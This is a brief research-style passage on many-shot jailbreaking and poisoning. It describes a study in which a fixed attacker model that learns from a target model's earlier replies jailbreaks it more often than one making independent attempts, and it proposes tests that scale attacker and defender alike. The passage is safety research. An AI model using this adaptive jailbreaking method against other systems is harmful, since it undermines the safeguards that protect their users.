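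Earlier studies of many-shot jailbreaking and poisoning counted the attacker's examples at several model sizes, but they didn't give the defender the same chance to learn. Wallace and colleagues isolated the attacker's learning more directly by using one fixed attacker model and comparing independent attempts with attempts in which it could learn from the target's earlier replies. For the same number of queries, learning from the replies gave a higher success rate, and the difference grew with the number of queries. The model's size and prior knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model was the same in both conditions. Repeating this comparison with attackers of several sizes, and giving defenders a matching test, would show whether using larger models improves learning more for one side than for the other.
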